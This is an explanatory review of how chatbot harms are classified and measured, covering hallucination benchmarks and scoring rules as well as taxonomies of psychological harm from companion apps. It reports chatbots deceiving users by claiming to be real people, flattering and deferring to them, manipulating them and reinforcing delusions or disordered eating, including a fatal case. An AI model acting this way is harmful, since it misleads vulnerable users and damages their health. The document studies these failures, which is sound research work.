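# Measuring and Classifying Harms from Chatbot Outputs: Factual Error and Psychological Harm

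## What counts as a harm from a chatbot's output?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take questions on almost any subject. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for these general-purpose systems and excludes narrower tools such as customer-service bots. Research on harm also covers companion apps such as Replika, which offer a simulated friend or partner. Researchers worry both that people will rely on false statements in replies and that conversations will leave people distressed, dependent or deluded. These harms sometimes occur together, but they arise in different ways, and a method that finds false statements can miss psychological harm completely.

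Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a sequence of words. Developers make one in two stages, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* explains. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of existing writing. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it, typically using human ratings, so that it follows instructions and gives helpful replies. The model produces a plausible continuation of the text, which may be false. It rarely makes mistakes in spelling and grammar, because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. It is more likely to get a stranger's birthday wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern and the training text may mention a particular one once or never. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,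 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved under simplified assumptions that a model fresh from pre-training will err on at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Fine-tuning and web search reduce the error rate but don't eliminate errors, and the false sentences read as smoothly as the true ones.

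In an earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It should have abstained, which means admitting ignorance or declining to answer.

### False about the world, or unfaithful to a source

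A factual error is a statement in an output that is false about the world. Researchers use "hallucination" more loosely, for faults that need different checks. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, separate factuality hallucinations, such as a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in London, from faithfulness hallucinations, in which fluent text departs from the material the user supplied or contradicts itself. Their example of unfaithfulness is a summary that adds a claim not found in the original passage on climate change. The added claim may be true, and a faithful summary of a mistaken article will repeat the article's mistakes.

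Which kind of error matters depends on the task. A tenant who asks for a summary of a lease needs it to match the lease, and someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller needs the correct dose. The terminology is also unsettled. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Its example of an intrinsic hallucination is a wrong count of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which is also false about the world. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

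### From output to outcome

A false statement from a chatbot causes harm only once somebody acts on it or feels something because of it. The path to harm runs from the output to what the user believes or feels, then to what the user does, and then to the outcome. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same path, separating a model's behaviour from its psychological impact (changed beliefs, attitudes and moods) and its behavioural impact (changed actions).

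Suppose a caretaker asks a chatbot how many people an old lift can carry, and it answers twelve when the true limit is six. The caretaker believes it and puts up a sign, and the lift fails with eleven people inside. Kalai and colleagues use lift capacity to show that some errors do more harm than others. A made-up expansion of an acronym can be just as false and convincing, but it usually does no harm. Even the wrong lift capacity may do no harm if the caretaker distrusts it or finds the manufacturer's plate.

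Ghosh and colleagues argue that a chatbot's format makes that distrust less likely. A search engine lists sources for the user to compare, while a chatbot writes a single answer with little sign that it is open to dispute. People tend to treat that answer as the word of a competent speaker, even when they know that software produced it.

Psychological harm is a worsening of a person's mental state or functioning. Dread or dependence counts as harm whether or not the user acts on it. A distressed user may also send another message, and the exchange that follows can add to the distress. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on older work in psychology, which holds that rumination intensifies distress and that repeated validation strengthens a belief even after contrary evidence has appeared. A delusional spiral is a long exchange of this kind, in which the user and chatbot reinforce a false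 belief that the user holds more and more firmly. The term appears in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which studied conversations from people who reported that chatbots had harmed them, so its sample is not representative of users in general.

Emotional effects may lead to physical harm. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) includes the case of a person who died after risky travel based on a false belief about a relationship with an AI. A case report like this gives the order of events, but it cannot establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

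A harm is an actual setback to a person's health, mind, money, reputation or relationships, and it comes at the end of the chain. A hazard, at or near the start, is an output or behaviour that could lead to harm, whether or not it does. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) makes the same distinction for AI in general. Its *Name it to tame it* calls an event that leads to harm an "incident" and one that "could plausibly lead" to an incident a "hazard". A risk factor is an observable chatbot behaviour with a plausible path to harm, such as claiming to be conscious. The wrong lift limit is a hazard on its own, whereas a risk factor may matter only when it recurs. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), defines eight risk factors and warns that a single detection is not evidence that anyone has been harmed.

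Sycophancy, a risk factor for harm, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Fine-tuning can encourage it. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots' social behaviour, divides sycophancy into deference (going along with a user's claims even when they are wrong or questionable) and flattery (unsolicited praise). Deference can add factual errors to a conversation, while flattery may contain no claims to fact-check.

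Chatbot output is anthropomorphic when it presents the chatbot as having human feelings, experience, a body or consciousness. Anthropomorphism is the human act of attributing such traits to the chatbot. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish how designers present a system from how users interpret it. Users can see a mind in a program that hasn't claimed to have one, which psychologists and computer scientists call the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, whose users read understanding into its fairly superficial language. Counting anthropomorphic replies therefore doesn't measure how many people have come to believe the chatbot has feelings.

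### What the text can reveal

Anyone with a reliable reference can identify a factual error from one reply. For example, Kalai's birth certificate would settle whether a chatbot gave his birthday correctly, regardless of the user's mood or the rest of the conversation. Some statements are vague or disputed, but the evidence still lies outside the user. However, the text alone doesn't show whether an error hurt anyone, so a count of factual errors measures hazards rather than actual harm.

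For psychological harm, even the hazard can be hard to see, and Ibrahim and colleagues give two reasons. Harmful behaviour may be compositional, where each reply looks benign and the harm comes from repetition. It may also be emergent, appearing only after several turns, so a test of opening replies would miss it. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) likewise describes harms from gradual exposure in which no single output is necessarily wrong. For example, someone who asks a chatbot every evening whether a friend is angry with them, and always gets a kind and sensible answer, might after some weeks be unable to sleep without asking, even though no reply in the log would look like the cause. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that repeated reassurance may weaken independent judgment in this way, but it presents this as a mechanism to investigate and does not assume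 that repeated use is harmful.

Whether a chatbot's output is harmful depends on the user as well as the text. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users with different vulnerabilities and aims, and found that the risk depended on the combination of vulnerability, aim and chatbot. The hypothesized danger was reinforcement of unusual beliefs for a user prone to psychosis and growing dependence for an insecurely attached one. Because the users were simulated, the experiment measured chatbot behavior, not effects on people. Participants in the workshop behind the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* made a related recommendation, that researchers distinguish harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that produce them and from the user's social and developmental circumstances.

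### Four combinations

Truth and psychological harm can vary independently. The four cases below are invented.

| | Psychologically harmful | Not psychologically harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **False** | A man who fears surveillance mentions clicks on his phone line. The reply states that clicks prove a wiretap. He stops sleeping and cuts off his family. | A reply gives the wrong founding year for a football club. The user loses a point in a quiz and forgets about it. |
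| **True** | A woman with an eating disorder asks for the calories in everything she eats. Every figure is correct, and she eats less each week. | A reply gives the correct boiling point of water at sea level to a pupil doing homework. |

A reply is false if it gets the facts wrong, but whether it is psychologically harmful depends on what happened to a particular person. The same calorie figures can harm one person without harming most others. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* lists a real case in which a chatbot advised a deficit of up to 1,000 calories a day, and gives the potential harm as reinforcement of disordered eating. Checking the arithmetic of such advice would not reveal the danger.

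Some replies fit neither row because they are not statements that could be true or false. One example is a plea to the user not to leave yet, which Akpinar and colleagues class as attachment reinforcement. Comfort, praise and promises of loyalty often can't be true or false either.

A false reply can cause harm even if it has no psychological effect on the user. A wrong dose can damage a liver, and a wrong tax deadline can lead to a fine. A false statement that a named person has a criminal conviction can lose that person a job offer, even if they have never used a chatbot and never learn why the offer fell through. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies healthcare safety, put misuse of chatbots in healthcare at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026, partly because they can give incorrect and sometimes dangerous answers, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over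 consumer use of health AI chatbots*. The ranking is based on the judgment of clinicians, engineers and safety analysts, not on a count of injured patients.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Researchers who study chatbots at scale have far more replies than people can read, so many use an LLM judge, a language model that grades chatbot outputs. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models and used one, Claude Opus 4.6, to check all the replies for violations of a code of conduct. The ranking of the models hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies instead. But judges that agree can still make the same mistake, so it is important to compare their grades with those of human readers.

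Precision and recall measure how well a judge or other detector works. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Akpinar and colleagues' best detector averaged 0.86 precision and 0.76 recall on human-labelled replies. If 100 replies in a collection contained a risk factor, a detector with those figures would find 76 of them and raise about 12 false alarms. Precision usually drops when the behaviour is rarer, because for every real case there are more replies without it that could trigger a false alarm.

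Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages that show a condition in a stated period. The figure can vary greatly depending on which of these is counted. A behaviour found in one message in a thousand could reach most users within a year if each receives several thousand messages. A detector's flag rate is not the same as prevalence. The detector that Akpinar and colleagues preferred flagged 1.5% of about 10,000 replies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with older ChatGPT models. They decline to call that figure a prevalence because they do not know how many cases the detector missed.

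Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A detector might find every claim of consciousness in a million replies and still be a poor test of psychological harm if such claims hurt hardly anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues see this problem in most current tests, because software can classify a reply as empathetic, but only a study of the user can establish whether the empathy fostered dependence. They propose running the human experiments first. Once those have linked a behaviour to an effect on people, researchers can use a cheap test of the text in place of the slower study of users.

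## How do existing schemes classify these harms?

Researchers have published dozens of lists of the harms AI can do. The lists differ partly because they classify different things: causes, chatbot behaviours, effects on people, or whole incidents taken from the news. For *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, Markham, Remfry and colleagues reviewed academic and press sources from 2024 and 2025 and arrived at 11 groups, including false information, emotional manipulation, overdependency, and physical or psychological harm. Because these groups cover both what a chatbot produces and what a person suffers, a case in which a user falls ill after believing a false reply belongs in two of them.

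A useful test of such lists is whether they keep outcomes, mechanisms and contexts apart, as participants in the Stanford Center for Digital Health workshop advised. For a single case, this means recording separately what happened to the person, how the chatbot contributed, and which of the person's circumstances mattered. The participants, who included researchers, company representatives, policymakers and public health experts, also called for clearer taxonomies and more uniform measurement.

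### General lists of risks

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, set the pattern for later schemes. It draws 21 risks from research in computer science, linguistics and the social sciences and groups them into six areas. One area is misinformation, and another is human-computer interaction, which includes the risk that people will trust a program too much because it seems human. Nobody had yet observed some of the 21 risks, so the taxonomy lists hazards to watch for rather than recorded injuries.

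The AI Risk Repository, a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also separates misinformation from human-computer interaction. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched systematically for earlier taxonomies and asked experts for more. By March 2025 they had extracted 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies. They could not fit broad causes and specific hazards into one scheme, so they built two. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after release. The domain taxonomy has seven subject areas with 24 subdivisions. It places a chatbot's false statement under misinformation and a user's emotional dependence under human-computer interaction.

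Misinformation makes up 4% of the risks in the database and human-computer interaction 7%. These percentages reflect what earlier authors wrote about and don't measure how often either harm occurs. The two domains also overlap. "False or misleading information" is defined to include physical, emotional or material harm to people who act on false beliefs, and "overreliance and unsafe use" to include harm to people who rely on AI in a medical emergency. Someone who follows a chatbot's wrong advice during a heart attack fits both definitions. By the Stanford standard, Slattery and colleagues did well to separate causes from domains, but neither of their taxonomies covers the user's circumstances.

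The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also classifies a chatbot's factual errors separately from a user's emotional attachment to it. Its generative AI profile of July 2024, a guide for organisations that build or use these systems, lists 12 risks. One is "confabulation", NIST's term for false content presented confidently. Another is "human-AI configuration", which covers over-reliance, emotional entanglement and inappropriate anthropomorphism, as well as people unreasonably rejecting a system's output.

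MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, sorts harms into categories that test designers can turn into prompts. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) defined 13 hazard categories and wrote 43,090 prompts for seven of them, imagining typical, malicious and vulnerable users. They warned against using this trial version to judge real systems. Its successor, AILuminate, has 12 categories, including suicide and self-harm, defamation, and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law. Neither ordinary factual error nor emotional dependence has its own category, so a chatbot could pass every test and still get simple facts wrong or make its users dependent on it.

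### Schemes built from incidents and complaints

The OECD sorts incidents by what they damage. Its types of harm include physical, psychological, reputational and economic harm, as well as harm to the environment, the public interest and human rights. It has no type for false information, because a falsehood is not itself an injury. A wrong dose that damages a liver counts as physical harm, and a false report of a criminal conviction counts as reputational harm. The scheme classifies outcomes cleanly but leaves out how they came about. The OECD also runs a monitor that uses language models to collect incidents from the news. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) puts its size at more than 17,000 incidents.

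Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, instead sorted incidents by how the harm arose. Researchers at Hoffmann's institution, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports. Hoffmann found six recurring mechanisms in these cases. Harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems are intentional. The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used.

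CSET had not chosen those first cases at random, so Hoffmann applied the mechanisms to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was the most common, appearing in 89. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose is an AI failure, while a companion app that works as designed but leaves a lonely user dependent is closer to integration harm. That dependence would probably never reach the database because, as Hoffmann points out, the harm that AI companions do to human relationships is rarely a single incident, and journalists favour stories that attract attention. The 89 failures are therefore not evidence that errors hurt more people than dependence does.

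*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies 499 incidents by both outcome and mechanism. Two of the researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. The paper treats hallucination as a mechanism, one of 14 "failure modes", and reports it in 56 incidents. The outcomes it records include misinformation (84 times), psychological harm (69) and physical harm (nine).

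Those totals depend heavily on the coding rules. Li and colleagues counted at most two harms per incident, keeping the most severe. When a report did not establish whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed someone had. For example, one user had a dog put down after a chatbot argued for it, and they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong. The totals therefore include hazards as well as harms.

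The psychological total is also easy to misread, because most of its 69 entries are for sexualisation (46) or harassment, abuse or intimidation (12). Many concern fake pornographic images of people who had never used the system that produced them. Over-reliance and addiction, which worry researchers who study companion apps, appear once each.

Social media posts can reveal complaints that never make the news. Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, gathered 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harm written between January 2025 and June 2026. They had a language model extract the problems described, merge duplicates, and arrange the 20,000 most common problems into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without using an existing taxonomy. Hallucinations and other inaccuracies appeared in 16% of posts, psychological distress in 14%, and general frustration in 45%. A post could fall into several categories.

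The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of MIT's 24 subdomains, partly covered eight and omitted three, including remote concerns such as the welfare of AI systems. It also included complaints that the MIT list lacks, such as grief when a company shuts down an AI companion or changes its personality.

The 16% and 14% figures are too weak a basis for concluding that error and distress are about equally common. When Rowe and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about three in ten of the posts the model had accepted did not fit their definition of AI harm. Two researchers who checked the category labels agreed with each other on only 72% of posts. The distress category also includes dread about AI in general, which people can feel without ever having used a chatbot.

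### Schemes built for psychological harm

A scheme made specifically for psychological harm can distinguish effects that a general list groups together. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025) presents one built from people's own accounts. The team, many of them at Microsoft, surveyed 283 people in 2024. They recruited mainly through a testing platform, where they looked for US adults who had personal experience of mental health problems and had suffered a negative psychological effect from a chatbot.

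Two researchers drafted categories from about a quarter of the answers, four refined them, and the whole team agreed on the final version. Seven people with similar personal experience then reviewed it in workshops. Such consensus can produce sensible categories, but it doesn't measure how often independent readers would assign the same account to the same category.

The resulting scheme has 19 chatbot behaviours, such as giving misinformation; 21 psychological impacts, such as having a false belief reinforced; and 15 contexts, such as a history of trauma or a lack of social connections. Of the schemes discussed here, it comes closest to the Stanford advice.

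Two composite characters that Chandra and colleagues assembled from the survey answers show the benefit. Both receive a harmful suggestion from a chatbot while under emotional strain. The chatbot tells John, who is restless but coping, to express his anger directly, and he begins to doubt the chatbot. It tells Leah, who is struggling with her body image, to "regain discipline", and she suffers physical harm. The chatbot's behaviour is the same in both cases, and the context accounts for much of the difference in outcome. It is strange to call John's loss of trust a harm, though, because a person who stops believing a source of bad advice may well be better off.

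About half the accounts described some interference with daily activities, and in 7.6% the effects lasted up to a year or more. Only people who had had a bad experience could take part, so these figures indicate how serious such experiences can be but not how common they are among users.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, based their classification on conversations instead. They collected 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They first tested categories from existing harm taxonomies, such as emotional harm and financial loss, on 400 excerpts. These categories mainly described outcomes, and they missed manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity. The team started again by classifying what the chatbot did, and identified 13 behaviours in six groups. The eight risk factors that Akpinar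 and colleagues use for automatic detection are also chatbot behaviours.

Zhang and colleagues also assigned the chatbot one of four roles, according to who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. The chatbot is a perpetrator if it starts the behaviour and carries it out, and an instigator if it pushes the user towards it. When the user starts the behaviour, the chatbot is a facilitator if it joins in and an enabler if it only encourages the user. These roles describe how the harm happens in more detail, but the scheme has no comparable set of categories for outcomes.

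Two people coded 400 new excerpts to test the categories. Their agreement exceeded 0.67 in every category on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o then coded most of the collection, after scoring an acceptable 0.66 against the human coders. The human coders found harmful behaviour in 454 of 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, or 23%, compared with 29% for the whole collection. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, so GPT-4o probably labelled excerpts harmful more readily than people did. Both figures come from screenshots that users chose to share, and the versions of Replika they show are now several years old.

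This scheme puts false statements in their own group, "mis/disinformation", which accounts for 18.7% of the harmful instances. The group includes errors about the world, such as Replika's statement that the French Open is a golf tournament, and false claims about the chatbot itself, such as that it no longer feels like an AI. Claims of the second kind are both factual errors and anthropomorphic outputs, so the 18.7% figure overstates the rate of ordinary mistakes.

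The newest of these schemes is the Taxonomy of Relational Risks. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) classified the behaviour of users rather than chatbots. They selected 44 of about 600 publications on reliance and attachment and drew from them 14 behaviours that may be signs of emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified or claiming that only the chatbot can meet one's needs. They also compiled 35 harms, including distress, loss of autonomy and divorce, from a separate set of 69 papers on harm in relationships, both between people and with AI.

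The researchers applied both lists to 114 conversations from 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out pure role-play. Three to five people coded each conversation. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, had a median of 0.76 across the 36 codes for which the team could calculate it. The other 13 codes, more than a third of the harm categories, had no confirmed example in the conversations and are therefore untested.

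Separating behaviours from harms made a large difference to the results. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but a visible harm appeared in only 10.5%. The 63.2% includes some very mild conduct. The most common behaviour was treating the chatbot as a companion with experiences of its own, which one user did by asking for a story about its life as a spy. The 10.5% may be too low, because users don't always mention in a chat what has gone wrong outside it. Nguyen and colleagues counted a harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI, so just describing a bad day at work did not count.

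The lists of behaviours and harms partly overlap, since emotional dependence on the AI is listed as a behaviour while "dependency" and "attachment" are listed as harms. The same remark could count as both a warning sign and a harm, which would make the two seem more closely connected than they are. This matters because the connection is still uncertain. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for a legislative commission in Virginia, likewise separates design features, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations, from emotional and relational risks. It found little scientific evidence of causal connections that hold across the population.

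### One death in four schemes

In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mental abilities had declined after a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta offered on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He set out to visit, fell while hurrying to catch a train, and died of his injuries a few days later.

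His death could go under false information, manipulation, emotional attachment or physical injury, depending on the scheme.

| Scheme | What it sorts | A likely filing | Another that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Risks, by subject area | False or misleading information | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot behaviours | Manipulation | Mis/disinformation |
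| Chandra and colleagues | Behaviours, impacts and contexts | Emotional attachment | Physiological harm |
| Li and colleagues | Incidents, by harm and failure | Loss of life | Spreading false beliefs |

Each of these classifications fits the case. The statement that the persona was a real woman was false, and the man acted on it. Zhang and colleagues define manipulation to include deception, and misinformation to include a chatbot's false claims about itself. The romantic messages point to attachment, and the man's death from the fall is a physical harm.

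The choice changes the totals. If Li and colleagues added the case to their 499 incidents, deaths would rise from five to six, and the two-harm limit would leave room for one more entry. Choosing false beliefs would raise misinformation from 84 to 85, while choosing manipulation, which they class as psychological, would raise psychological harm from 69 to 70. His attachment to the persona might not be recorded at all. The coders could still record hallucination as the failure mode, because they set no limit on failure modes.

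The Replika study counts each harmful excerpt under only one behaviour. A chatbot's claim to be human could count as misinformation, which makes up 18.7% of harmful instances, or as manipulation, which makes up 3.5%. Reclassifying one excerpt among more than 10,000 would barely change these percentages, but a rule that classified every such claim as manipulation would lower the misinformation figure and raise the manipulation figure, even though Replika's messages were the same.

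A record that followed the Stanford advice would avoid the choice by listing the outcome (a fatal fall), the mechanism (a false claim to be real and a romantic invitation) and the context, which would include the man's cognitive impairment. Researchers counting deaths, false claims or vulnerable users could all find the case, but they would still have to decide whether the chatbot caused the death. Hoffmann counts a case as AI harm only if there is a direct link between the system's behaviour and the injury, whereas Li and colleagues treat the failures and harms in their reports as correlated and generally draw no causal conclusion. The man would presumably not have been running for that train without the invitation, but his fall is a less direct result of a chatbot's words than an overdose taken on its instructions would be.

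## How is the rate of factual error measured?

The simplest way to measure factual error is to ask a chatbot questions with known answers and count its mistakes. The error rate depends on how researchers treat questions the chatbot declines to answer. Researchers also check long answers claim by claim, compare answers with a document, ask about things that do not exist, and question the chatbot about a simulated world.

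### Short questions with known answers

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, set the pattern for many later tests. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced it, limits the test to short questions, 4,326 in all, because a long reply can contain dozens of claims, which are much harder to check. A typical question asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. An LLM judge compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

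*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the SimpleQA set to 1,000 questions because the original had wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. The model has no web search, so the benchmark tests what the model can recall from training.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. A program writes the questions from authoritative publications, then rewrites or discards the ambiguous ones. The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident. The judge can also mark an answer partially correct, for example when the reference answer is 24.8 and the model gives 25.

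### One set of replies, several error rates

Suppose two models each take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 40. In the formulas below, c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, a the number of abstentions and N the total number of questions.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
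|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 70% | 55% |
| Errors among all questions | i / N | 20% | 5% |
| Errors among attempted answers | i / (c + i) | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | i / (i + a) | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| Right minus wrong | c − i | 50 | 50 |
| Right minus three times wrong | c − 3i | 10 | 40 |

The three error rates have different uses. Errors as a share of all questions show how likely a false reply is before someone asks a question. Errors as a share of attempted answers show how likely an answer is to be false once someone has it. The third rate measures how often the model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. Jackson and colleagues call this the "hallucination rate", and they count partially correct answers in its denominator but not as errors.

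The hallucination rate is easy to misread. In their 2025 results, one version of GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies only to the 61% of questions it failed to answer fully correctly, so it gave false answers to about 49% of the whole test. The rate can also get worse when a model improves. If model A learned the right answers to the ten questions on which it had abstained, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 66.7% to 100%, because every remaining failure would be an error.

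Some tests combine correctness and caution in a single score. Haas and colleagues use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. Model A scores 73.7 and model B 68.8, so model A ranks higher despite making four times as many errors. The AA-Omniscience index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, and both models score 50. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

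### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

If a test counts only correct answers, an abstention scores the same as an error. Suppose model B guesses on the 40 questions it had skipped and gets ten right. Its accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, but its errors rise from 5 to 35. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would show the improvement but not the additional errors.

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that false answers survive fine-tuning because benchmark scoring rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing, so guessing raises its expected score whenever p is above zero. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who optimise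 for such tests will tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations contribute to hallucinations by setting the wrong incentives, not by causing them directly.

They propose deducting points for errors and telling the model how many. The instructions give a confidence threshold t, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right, p, is greater than t. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. For 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

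The last two rows of the table therefore correspond to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. Model A attempted 30 more questions than model B and got 15 more right and 15 more wrong. With a penalty of 1, these extra answers cancel out, but with a penalty of 3 they lower model A's score by 30 points, which is the whole difference between its 10 and model B's 40. Which model is better depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

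Ideally the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user. Their scheme gives a wrong birthday the same penalty as a wrong drug dose. They also want confidence thresholds added to the mainstream benchmarks, since a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

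### Objections to the guessing argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better scoring cannot solve the problem because a language model cannot detect when it lacks a basis for an answer. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase the model learns to produce in certain contexts.

Models have some usable information about their own reliability. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) examined the probability that models assigned to the words of their own answers. When one right and one wrong answer were chosen at random, the right one had the higher probability in 73% to 86% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the confidence of one model, Gemma 27B, predicted when it would abstain, and that it abstained more as the confidence threshold in its instructions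 rose. This information is far from perfect, and no scoring rule could use it to prevent every error.

Models may not follow the rule even when the instructions state it, which is a harder problem. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

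Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai's team, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored below a model that always abstains.

The original proposal was to change the incentives under which developers build models, and most of these models had not learned this scoring rule in training, so the results don't refute the proposal. Moon also trained models on the rule, with mixed results. One model, trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75, a threshold not used in training, another model trained the same way scored better than it would have by always abstaining.

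Some errors may have little to do with guessing. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out. Across eight model set-ups, the share of wrong choices ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models received only the scientists' names as options. Models made many of these errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts. In these cases they failed to apply facts they could recall, so a penalty for guessing might not help much.

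The share of the overall error rate that comes from bad incentives is therefore unknown. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the same point about the 2025 paper, which names both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes but does not measure how much each contributes. The arithmetic of guessing is sound, but it doesn't establish how many errors better scoring would prevent.

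### Checking long answers claim by claim

People often ask chatbots for explanations, biographies and advice, which are hard to grade as simply right or wrong. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) divides a reply into short claims that each state one fact. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. A checker then decides whether a reference source such as Wikipedia supports each claim. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

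This share doesn't measure how much the reply tells the reader. A reply with four supported claims out of five scores 80%, and one with 36 out of 40 scores 90%, although the second contains four unsupported claims and the first only one. A model can also keep its score high by saying very little. LongFact, a 2024 successor, therefore also compares the number of supported facts in a reply with the number a reader would want. If a reader would want 20, the first reply supplies only a fifth of them. LongFact's checker searches Google for each claim, which gives it wider coverage than a fixed source. With either method, an unsupported claim may still be true, because the source may not mention it.

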